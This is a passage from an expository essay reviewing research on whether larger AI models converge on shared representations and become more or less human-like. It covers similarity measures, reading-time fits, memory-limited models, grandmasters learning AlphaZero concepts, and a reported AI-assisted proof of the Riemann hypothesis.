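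### Evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each model. Models that did well on more of the 19 test tasks had more similar representations, while weak models varied widely. However, 49 of the 78 models shared one small design and were trained on different sets of images, some of them synthetic. Much of the difference in ability therefore probably came from training data, not size.

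The researchers also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model represented each picture, the language model represented its caption, and they checked whether the two representations had the same neighbours. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. This result is more relevant to the argument from limits because agreement increased, even though a language model that grows while the vision model stays the same usually becomes less similar to it in size.

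The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and a perfect 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

Language models show a similar pattern when compared with one another. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had models name concepts from their descriptions. Models whose arrangement of concepts was closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tests (correlation 0.83). The weak models differed from LLaMA3-70B in different ways.

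### Why more capacity might bring models together

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. One is that general models have to do many tasks, and fewer representations work well for ten tasks than for one. Park's networks fit this explanation, since their representations were more alike after they learned several geometric tasks about the same cities.

Capacity is another possible reason larger models might become more alike. If one representation is best, two small networks may be unable to form it and learn different substitutes, while two larger networks could both learn it. This resembles Olah's explanation of why concepts become clearer as networks grow. Under this hypothesis, loosening a limit makes networks more alike instead of letting them drift apart. But the hypothesis assumes that the same representation is best for both networks, and Harwood's pixel game shows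 that this may not hold if their goals differ.

The last cause is a bias towards simplicity. A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, including complicated ones. Yet networks tend to find simple solutions even when nothing in their training explicitly rewards simplicity, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. If they are right, a network will keep compressing even when it has enough memory that it no longer needs to.

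They also prove convergence for an idealised kind of network that learns which observations occur together. In such a network, the similarity of two observations is

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant. Suppose that robins and nests each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%. They then occur together four times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 4. A network trained on pictures and one trained on captions would learn the same similarities, provided that each event had exactly one picture and one caption, and that nobody could confuse it with another event. Real pictures and captions do not meet this condition. Huh and colleagues accept that two models cannot fully converge if their inputs contain different information. A picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example.

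### How size inflates the scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common.

Part of the problem is that networks can score above zero by chance. If someone reassigned network B's four numbers to the animals at random, its average score against A would be 1/3 on both measures. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items, so network size does not affect it. For CKA, the chance level rises with the number of independent directions in which a network's activity varies. With 1,001 items, it is 0.1 if both networks' activity varies equally in 100 directions, and 0.5 if it varies equally in 500. Larger networks usually have more units, so they can score higher on CKA by chance.

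Having more layers can also raise similarity scores by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 10-layer networks allow 100 comparisons, while a 24-layer network and a 32-layer network allow 768. The highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that the pictures have the wrong ones, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and find a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

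(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of vision models in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between items, even those close together. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on which things are near each other.

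This weaker form of convergence may be enough for shared concepts. Two models can both group the robin with the owl even if they represent the squirrel as less similar by different amounts.

### Agreement on cars in general

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that 1,024 items are too few to test whether models agree on fine distinctions. If a collection contains only two cars, a vision model and a language model will probably both pick the second car as the first one's nearest neighbour. In a much larger collection, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption that mentions the same model of car.

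Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original items and looked for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score is still about 12,000 times chance, but identical representations would score 1 in a collection of any size. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

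Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of each collection, or 150,000 neighbours in the largest, the overlap between vision and language models stayed about the same. In a collection of a million items, better language models agreed more with vision models when the researchers counted the nearest 1%, but not when they counted only the nearest ten.

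The vision and language models thus share the concept *car* but subdivide it differently. Both subdivisions could be refined concepts, since each can leave the boundary of *car* unchanged. The models' inputs are a likely cause of the difference, because a photograph always shows the car from some angle and a caption rarely mentions it. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Agreement was tested with longer captions on a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Measured by CKA, agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement among vision models. It reached only 51–58% on a measure that compares the order of all the distances. Within single categories, it reached 77–85% on that same measure, so the models also shared a good deal of fine structure.

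To test whether the original trend has continued in newer language models, Koepke and colleagues also examined 55 models using the original 1,024 items. Among the models that did best on reasoning and knowledge tests, agreement with vision models had levelled off instead of rising as predicted. The trend partly continued on simpler language tests. The levelling off is evidence against steady convergence, but agreement should have fallen if looser limits drove models apart.

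### How the choice of layers changes the trend

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace part of the dispute to choices in measurement. They point out that counting a fixed number of neighbours in a larger collection compares the models at a finer scale. In their test, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 photographs to 0.0085 with 16,384. Overlap between vision models fell much less, and overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting point barely changed. The steeper fall between vision and language models therefore reflects real disagreement at fine scales as well as the choice of measurement.

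Shi and colleagues' objection to the calibration result is more serious. They measured how consistently CKA rose with the size of the language model in four families of models, on a scale where 1 means that it always rose and −1 means that it always fell:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
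| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers that matched best. In the first three families, this chance score grew at least as fast as the observed score, so calibration removed or reversed the trend. When the researchers instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that whether models converge in their overall geometry is still an open question.

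The neighbour trend also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Some units in language models have extreme values that can dominate the distances, so Huh and colleagues limited these values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92, meaning larger models looked less like vision models. Limiting extreme values is reasonable, but a result that reverses without this step is not strong evidence for either convergence or drift. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each in this test, so their trends could easily be due to chance.

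### Related items and the distances between them

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure uses each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. In network A, the links are robin–owl, owl–bat and bat–squirrel. Network C has the same three links, so its overlap with A is 1, although the owl's nearest neighbour differs between them. Network B joins the robin to the squirrel instead of the owl to the bat, so it shares two of its three links with A.

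Across the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, tree overlap increased with model size, much as neighbour overlap did, even after calibration. You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about its length. Under a rule that cut the weight to 39% for a 10% disagreement, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. Stricter rules also flattened the trend with model size. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

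Shi and colleagues dispute the global part of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The models also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not show that this agreement grows with model size.

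Models could agree on neighbours but not on distances if they represent the same attributes with different weights. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a network represents each object as a combination of a few attributes. For example, the robin and the owl share feathers, wings and a beak, so they will be neighbours in any network that gives these attributes reasonable weight, but their distance from the squirrel will vary with the weights. When the researchers extracted such attributes from vision and language models, the attributes often matched more closely across models than the full representations did, which supports this explanation.

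Bangachev and colleagues also found that models agree more about common words than rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of how often the word occurs, so a word that is 100 times as common has about a tenth of the noise. Here a *tight* limit on data makes models less alike, as it did with the two learners in the mushroom example.

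### Similar representations and different answers

Most of these comparisons do not examine how a model uses its representations. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they looked for the first layer whose activity predicted, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. They treated the layers before this one as before the decision and the rest as after it. Average CKA between models working on the same problems was 0.875 before the decision and 0.274 after it, so their representations were similar in the earlier layers and much less similar in the later ones.

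The size of this drop is uncertain. Usama and Chang report 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. They also did not use Gröger and colleagues' calibration. Untrained networks with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 they report for trained networks. Similar designs can therefore produce high CKA between language models even when neither model has learned anything.

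Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). The gap was about the same when they included two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. If models became alike by representing the world correctly, they should be more alike on the problems that most got right. Only mathematics showed that pattern, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. In other subjects, models that succeed may do so in different ways.

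Models with similar representations may still differ in what they can do. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* argues that with a fixed budget for each word, a model's abilities depend on how it can access earlier text. In a small experiment, a network with a fixed-size memory got over 99% of exact-recall questions wrong. Adding one layer that could look back over the whole input removed all the errors. So two models could share the concept *apple* even if only one can recall which apple the text mentioned at the start. In that case, their different limits would affect what they can do with a concept more than which concepts they have.

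### Limits that all the models share

The language models compared by Shi and colleagues and by Usama and Chang range from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, about a thousandfold difference. There is no consistent evidence that models become less alike as they grow over this range. Coarse agreement between vision and language models mostly increases or levels off, while the evidence on exact distances is mixed. But all these models have limited resources, and a thousandfold increase in parameters is still far from the unlimited computation of Nozick's Martians. Depth, width and parameter count also tend to increase together within a model family, so the comparisons do not show which loosened limit is responsible for a change.

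Models may also converge for reasons other than the structure of the world. Many of them learned from overlapping data that people produced. Huh and colleagues add that researchers favour designs that run well on available hardware and often try to build systems that reason as people do. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that have to do many tasks well. A system that only has to predict the structure of proteins might find a shortcut that no other system uses, and they think such shortcuts will matter more if energy or computation becomes scarce. On that view, tighter limits could make concepts less similar.

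Models can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. In Koepke and colleagues' study, six language models from different families agreed almost perfectly (scores of 0.94 to 0.98) on which captions within a category were most alike. The researchers did not ask people to compare the same captions, so the models may have agreed on distinctions that people would not make.

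## Do larger models become more like people?

Some researchers ask people which things are alike to test whether people and models share concepts. Others record how long people take to read each word, or what mistakes they make, to test whether a model processes language as people do. A model could pass one test and fail the other, just as a slow reader and a fast reader can have the same concept of a bird.

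If the argument from limits is right, models should become less like people as they outgrow human limits, and more like people when researchers give them a human limit, such as a short memory.

### The odd one out

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million judgements from 5,301 people. For each judgement, a person saw photographs of three different objects and chose the odd one out. Given a robin, an owl and a bat, for example, most people might choose the bat. To get a network's answer, the researchers found the two photographs with the most similar representations and took the third as the odd one out. Random answers would match people's a third of the time. Because people often disagree with one another, even a perfect predictor would match them only 67% of the time.

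A vision network's size made no difference to how well it matched people. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, hardly mattered either (correlation 0.10). Its training objective, meaning what it learned to do, mattered more. Networks of the same design matched people to quite different degrees when their objectives differed, while those with the same objective scored about the same even if their designs differed.

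The researchers then reweighted and combined the numbers in each network's representations to best fit the human choices, and tested the result on objects they had left out. After this adjustment, the best networks matched people's choices 60% to 61.5% of the time, about four-fifths of the way from chance to the maximum. These networks had learned from pictures with captions or from a very large set of labelled photographs. They therefore already contained most of the information behind the human choices, but weighted it differently. Concepts related to food and animals were easier to recover than those related to sport or royalty.

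More varied training data brought networks closer to people, but the gains seemed to level off. Networks trained on captioned datasets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images scored similarly. Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more scaling would close the remaining gap.

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Muttenthaler and others adjusted networks to fit the odd-one-out choices while preserving which pictures each network already treated as close neighbours. The adjusted networks agreed better with people and did better on various vision tasks, so human concepts were useful to systems whose limits are quite different from people's. But people had designed the tasks, which may have favoured human concepts.

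### A peak at low accuracy

Another experiment found that likeness to people rises and then falls. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) used people's judgements about small patches of photographs. People saw a patch and two distorted versions of it, such as a blurred one and one with altered colours, and said which was closer to the original. A network's score is the percentage of these judgements it matches. People score only 73.9 because they often disagree with one another, and an untrained network scores 64.3.

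Across 722 networks, scores first rose with ImageNet accuracy and then fell. They were highest among networks that classified only 20% to 40% of photographs correctly. A six-layer network scored 69.1, while the much more accurate EfficientNet-B5, which classified 66.3% of photographs correctly, scored 67.2. EfficientNet-B5's advantage over the untrained network was about 40% smaller than the six-layer network's. Making networks deeper or wider, or training them for longer, produced the same rise and fall.

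It is still unknown why accurate networks do worse. They might learn to ignore distortions, since a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, but Kumar and colleagues found no correlation between a network's score and its sensitivity to distortions.

These judgements are about appearance more than concepts. Two people can share the concept *dog* and disagree about which of two distorted photographs of a dog looks worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that intermediate layers of small networks best match judgements about distortions, while the final layers best match odd-one-out choices.

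Brain recordings show yet another pattern. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which more accurate vision networks better predicted activity in the brains of primates recognising objects. The relationship was weaker among the most accurate networks, which is closer to levelling off than to falling.

### Shades of colour

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven vision networks with a model of human colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. The model has 86 overlapping categories, so a colour can be partly *red* and partly *dark red*. Igali and Shamoi showed the networks 330 colours on shaded spheres and checked whether each network and the human model agreed on which colours were most alike. Four of the training methods came with a smaller and a larger network:

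| What the networks learned to do | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in hidden parts of pictures | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| Match different views of a picture | 0.576 | 0.548 |
| Match pictures with captions | 0.563 | 0.533 |
| Name the object in a picture | 0.560 | 0.457 |

The scores are correlations. The larger network scored lower in three of the four pairs, but the difference clearly exceeded the uncertainty only in the last pair. How the networks were trained made more difference than their size, as it did with the odd-one-out choices. Networks trained to fill in missing parts of pictures probably did best because they had to keep details of colour. A network that only has to name the object can discard those details, because a car can be any colour.

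### Word meanings and listeners' brains

Some evidence suggests that language models become more like people as they get larger. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 people and five language models to rate 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten scales, such as how strongly each word relates to space, emotion or social life. They ranked the models by estimated size, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and compared how the ten scales were related in each set of ratings. Models ranked as larger matched people more closely, but rank accounted for only about 16% of the variation in how closely the models matched individual raters.

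The researchers also used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to record one person telling eight stories and 22 people listening to them. They then tested how well the word ratings could predict the listeners' brain activity from the speaker's. Every model's ratings worked about as well as the human ratings, but the models differed from people in which scales contributed to the prediction and in which brain regions. This difference shrank as rank increased, and rank accounted for about 21% of the variation.

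Emotion was the main exception. Higher-ranked models were not significantly closer to people in how they rated words for emotion, or in how those ratings related to brain activity. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn the meanings of emotional words partly through bodily and social experience, which models trained on text lack. If so, more memory or computation would not close the gap between models and people.

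The upward trend is uncertain. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so the ranking relies on outside estimates. In the comparison of ratings, the only significant differences were between GPT-3.5 and the other four models. DeepSeek-v3 ranked second from the bottom, yet its ratings and the human ratings had one of the two largest overlaps in the brain activity they explained. The experiment also tested the models' answers about words, not their internal representations. In Shani and colleagues' study, which did examine representations, agreement with human categories in English neither rose nor fell consistently with model size.

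### Larger models predict reading times less well

Reading times are a test of processing. People usually take longer over words they don't expect. A language model gives each word a probability on the basis of the words before it, which researchers convert into a measure called surprisal:

surprisal = log₂ [1 / P(word given the preceding words)].

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers first predict reading times from simple facts such as word length. They then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. A large improvement means that people slow down on words to which the model gives a low probability.

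Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They compared the models with data from 181 people who read stories one word at a time, pressing a button to continue, and with the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model fitted both sets of data best, and the fit got worse with each increase in size.

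The larger models differed from human readers mainly in predicting names, other nouns and adjectives too easily. For example, a little-known politician's name may have appeared often enough in a large model's training data for the model to predict the surname from the first name, while a reader who has never heard of the politician slows down. Oh and Schuler concluded that large models memorise too much for their predictions to match human expectations.

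*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) varied model size and training data separately. Most models of now-common sizes fit human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and then their expectations moved away from those of people. Large models fit poorly mainly because of the amount of data they were trained on. Very small networks also fit poorly, so a model needs a certain capacity to have human-like expectations. Loosening the limits on size and data therefore makes models more like human readers at first, and then less like them.

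### Too much knowledge or too little time

Memorised names may be only part of the explanation. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that readers' eyes move on before the brain can work out what the sentence means. On average, people look at a word for less than a quarter of a second, and they need at least 0.11 seconds of that to prepare the next eye movement. So a reader commits to leaving a word less than half a second after first looking at the word before it. By then the brain may still be processing the previous word, and can hardly have combined the whole sentence into one interpretation.

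Michaelov and Levy therefore expected reading times to depend on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. They tested this with three families of language models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using versions saved at different points in training. The models' predictions grew more similar to these two-word statistics early in training, then less similar as the models learned to use more of the context. The fit to reading times rose and fell at almost the same points. For the time people spent on a word before first leaving it, the two trends had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 in every family and on both sets of reading data.

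This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a human limit on *time* shapes reading speed. It also implies that a model could predict reading times badly and still resemble people in how it understands sentences. Some evidence for this comes from the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a person sees or hears a word. Researchers associate it with the brain activating what it has stored about the word. Michaelov and Levy cite work in which better language models were better at predicting the N400 but not at predicting reading times. Scaling up can thus make a model more like people in one respect and less like them in another.

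### Giving models a human-like memory

The models compared so far differ in many ways. A more direct test is to train two models that are identical except that one has a human-like limit. Most such experiments restrict memory. Current language models are transformers, networks that draw on earlier text through parallel mechanisms called attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and a token from hundreds of words ago can have as much weight as the last one, whereas people quickly forget the exact words they have read.

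Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, trained small models with a bias towards recent words. In each head, the weight of an earlier token is proportional to

exp(relevance − m × distance),

where relevance is the head's usual score for the token, distance is how many tokens back it is, and m sets how fast the memory fades. The four heads in each layer had different values of m, from 1/4 to 1/256. For a token 20 places back, the bias reduces the weight to less than 1% of its usual value in the first head, but only to about 92% in the last, before the head rescales the weights to add up to one.

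The researchers measured the fit to reading times on six collections of human data and added up the results:

| Version of the model | Total improvement from surprisal |
|---|---|
| No bias | 2,149 |
| Mixed bias, added only after training | 2,088 |
| Same bias in every head, best value of m | 2,288 |
| Mixed bias, present during training | 2,553 |

The bias improved the fit by 19%, but only when it was present during training. About 60% of the gain came from one dataset, from 14 people reading an Agatha Christie novel, and almost none came from the newspaper editorials. The best version also had some heads that hardly forgot anything. The model relied less on the heads that forgot fastest when connecting pronouns with what they referred to, often many words earlier, than when connecting verbs with their subjects. The bias also made the small model better at predicting words, so the fit may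 have improved for that reason and not because the model's memory became more human.

Clark also took part in a larger study that did not confirm the benefit. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models of two sizes on three sets of text and compared several kinds of memory limit. None of them fitted reading times significantly better than an unrestricted model. The mixed recency bias did better in only two of the six combinations of size and text, and it did worse in the one closest to the earlier experiment. That combination was a two-layer model trained on about two billion tokens from the same collection, although Bu and colleagues went through the text ten times instead of once.

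The harshest limit, which let each layer look back only two, three or five tokens, worsened the fit to reading times the most. Models with this limit fitted significantly worse than unrestricted ones in every combination. Model size may explain why Michaelov and Levy instead found that simple two-word statistics fit best. Bu and colleagues' models were small, and among them better word prediction went with a better fit to people (correlation 0.92), so a limit that makes such a model predict worse also makes it less like a reader. The same limit might make a large model more like a reader if it already predicts words better than people do.

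Limits that depended on the content of the text came closest to helping. In psychological theories of this kind, people forget a word because similar words have come in between, not just because time has passed. Models with such limits ranked first in five of the six combinations, but their lead was not statistically significant.

Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, designed their limit to resemble human memory more closely. Their models remembered the last few words perfectly, and everything earlier faded along a curve based on studies of human forgetting. For each model, they trained a second one with perfect memory, using the same random starting point and the same text in the same order. The text was either 10 million words, about as many as a child receives in the first two to five years, or 100 million,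 about as many as a child receives by the age of 12.

The fading memory made the models slightly better at predicting words and raised their accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, by 1 percentage point with the smaller set of text and 2.3 points with the larger. But although their memory was now more like a person's, the models fit human reading times less well. This happened with both sets of text, whether the human data came from button presses or eye movements. Thamma and Heilbron could not attribute the worse fit to too much training data or to memorisation.

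They suggest that fading memory helps because most grammatical relationships are between nearby words. A built-in bias towards nearby words is useful when a model has little text to learn from, but a model trained on trillions of tokens could learn the pattern without it. This fits Griffiths's point that learners with little data need strong biases. It also means one limit can compensate for another, so loosening only one may have effects that are hard to predict.

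These three experiments are the best tests so far of whether a human-like memory makes a model read more like people, and their results conflict even on the direction of the effect. None of them tested whether limited memory changes which things a model treats as alike. The closest test of that is still the colour game, in which networks restricted to single words developed simpler colour categories.

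### Human mistakes without human limits

A limit might be easier to see in people's mistakes than in their reading speed. "The key to the cabinet are on the table" and "The key to the cabinets are on the table" are both ungrammatical, but people read "are" more slowly in the first. One explanation is that when they reach the verb, they search their memory for its subject and sometimes retrieve *cabinets* by mistake because it is plural, so they miss the error. Meaning can mislead people in a similar way. They find it more plausible that a drawer with a *knife* cuts bread than that a drawer with a *handle* does.

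Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, built a model that can search its memory only once per word, as some psychological theories assume of people. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which amounts to 144 searches per word. Timkey and Linzen tested both models on sentences from an experiment in which people judged whether a verb was a plausible continuation.

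The same kinds of words misled the limited model and people, and words that were misleading in both number and meaning had a larger effect on each. But the surprisal of the unrestricted GPT-2 showed the same pattern, so the tight limit was not necessary for human-like mistakes. The limit's main advantage was that researchers could see in one place which word the model had retrieved, whereas in GPT-2 one head responded to misleading number and another to misleading meaning.

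The limited model also overestimated how much people forget. When there was no misleading word, people correctly rejected the bad continuations 75% to 90% of the time. The model's single search would predict only about 53% to 56%, because it spread its attention over many words instead of concentrating it on one.

### More than one curve

Olah expected networks' concepts to become clearer up to about human level and stranger beyond it. Two of the human comparisons rise and then fall, but both peak below human level. Agreement with people about distorted pictures is highest among networks that misclassify most photographs. Language models fit human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training. By then they have processed well over ten times as many words as Thamma and Heilbron estimate for a 12-year-old, but they are still much less capable than an adult. Agreement on odd-one-out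 choices shows no peak, although by some measures the best vision networks were already more accurate on ImageNet than the best individual people.

Olah's explanation for the final fall, that stronger networks move to alien concepts, does not fit the reading results well either. Large models predict the names in a newspaper too easily because they have read more about those people. A human expert on those people would presumably also read the names faster, without needing any new concepts. If Michaelov and Levy are right, part of the fall also comes from how quickly people's eyes move, which has little to do with what a sentence means to the reader.

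All these scores measure only how far a model departs from people. A low score could mean that the model has an alien concept, a concept with different boundaries that people could learn, or a familiar concept that it applies with more knowledge than people have.

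## Can people learn the concepts of systems that outperform them?

If a system sorts things differently from people, researchers can test whether its concepts are alien by trying to teach them to someone. The most informative cases are systems that already outperform every person in some field. Chess has had such systems for decades, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for generations.

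### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, for concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach those concepts to some of the world's best players.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the activity of AlphaZero's network, which means a set of weights, one for each unit. A position's score on that concept is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by its weight. To find the weights, they compared pairs of positions, such as one from a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and one from a line it rejected, and looked for weights that gave the first position in each pair the higher score.

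Suppose the network had only three units. In one pair, their activity is 3, 1, 2 for the preferred position and 1, 1, 4 for the other. In another pair, it is 5, 0, 1 for the preferred position and 2, 3, 1 for the other. A direction that counts only the first unit scores the preferred position higher both times, by 3 to 1 and 5 to 2. A direction that counts only the third unit fails because it scores the preferred position lower in the first pair, by 2 to 4.

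A large network has so many possible directions that most are probably of no interest, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for novelty and teachability. A concept counted as novel if it contained information missing from human games, and as teachable if another AI system could learn it. For each concept that passed both filters, they selected chess puzzles that illustrate it, called prototypes, along with their solutions.

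The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions. They tried to solve some of the puzzles, studied examples with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried again. Schut and colleagues report that all four did better after studying the examples.

The study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues call it preliminary. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. Some of the improvement could also come from getting used to the puzzles. A comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles of the same difficulty would help rule this out.

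It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Two concepts with different boundaries can apply to mostly the same cases, so a player might find AlphaZero's move by stretching a familiar idea to cover it. Even that would be a useful result, because it would mean the new concept was close enough to an old one for people to use it.

Griffiths suggested that Go experts found some machine moves alien because a machine with enough computation doesn't need subgoals. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can learn to find at least some such moves. However, the grandmasters had spent most of their lives on chess, and a beginner might need years to learn the same concepts or get nothing from the same lessons.

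### Seventeen million lines

Unlike a chess puzzle, which shows which move is best, a proof is supposed to show why something is true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of computer-checked Lean code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes how Rubinstein and others confirmed that the proof is correct.

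A computer check establishes that a theorem is true without teaching anyone the concepts behind it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's reaction: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof's length is poor evidence that it relies on alien concepts, since a list of 17 million additions would be just as long and would need only one concept.

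Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, which prove the same five theorems at less than half a percent of the original length. Alpöge had not tried to keep the original short. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said a written version would take over 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that most of the material was probably unnecessary.

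Any proof is also far longer in Lean, where every step must be filled in. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians' proofs often have gaps and rely on what other mathematicians already know. Human proofs are short partly because their readers share the author's concepts.

A better test is how much of the proof people can restate in terms they already have. The computer scientist Stan Letovsky wrote his doctoral thesis on a similar question about software, using transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they worked on existing code. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that some of the answers carry over to proofs. His thesis included a computer model of how to recognise recurring motifs in a program. If people read proofs this way, a long proof made of known motifs would be slow to read but not hard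 to understand, and a single unknown motif could stop a reader even in a short proof.

Rubinstein has begun to restate the Riemann proof in the style of classical number theory. With the help of several AI systems, he finished a draft of a 265-page guide two days after the announcement. The guide derives the hypothesis from two estimates, which follow from published theorems, and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers (numbers such as 8 and 9). It reduces the inequality to 13 further statements in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright.

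So mathematicians can already follow the top level of the argument using concepts they have. Any new concepts would be in the proofs of the 13 statements, which may need them even though the statements themselves use familiar terms. A child can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Andrew Wiles's proof uses concepts that take years to learn.

De Toffoli and Duede argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. By that definition, the Lean files do not yet contain a proof, though the theorem is true either way. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, distinguishes a result's "right proof" from its "first proof" and considers finding the right one especially valuable. If he is right, a machine's first proofs may be a poor guide to its concepts, since an odd idea may disappear when someone finds a better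 proof.

### A proof that experts have followed

Work on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is further along. Roughly, the conjecture is that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis turned this into a question about the *influence* of each bit of the data. A bit's influence is the squared change in a quantity when that bit flips, averaged over all possible inputs.

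PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

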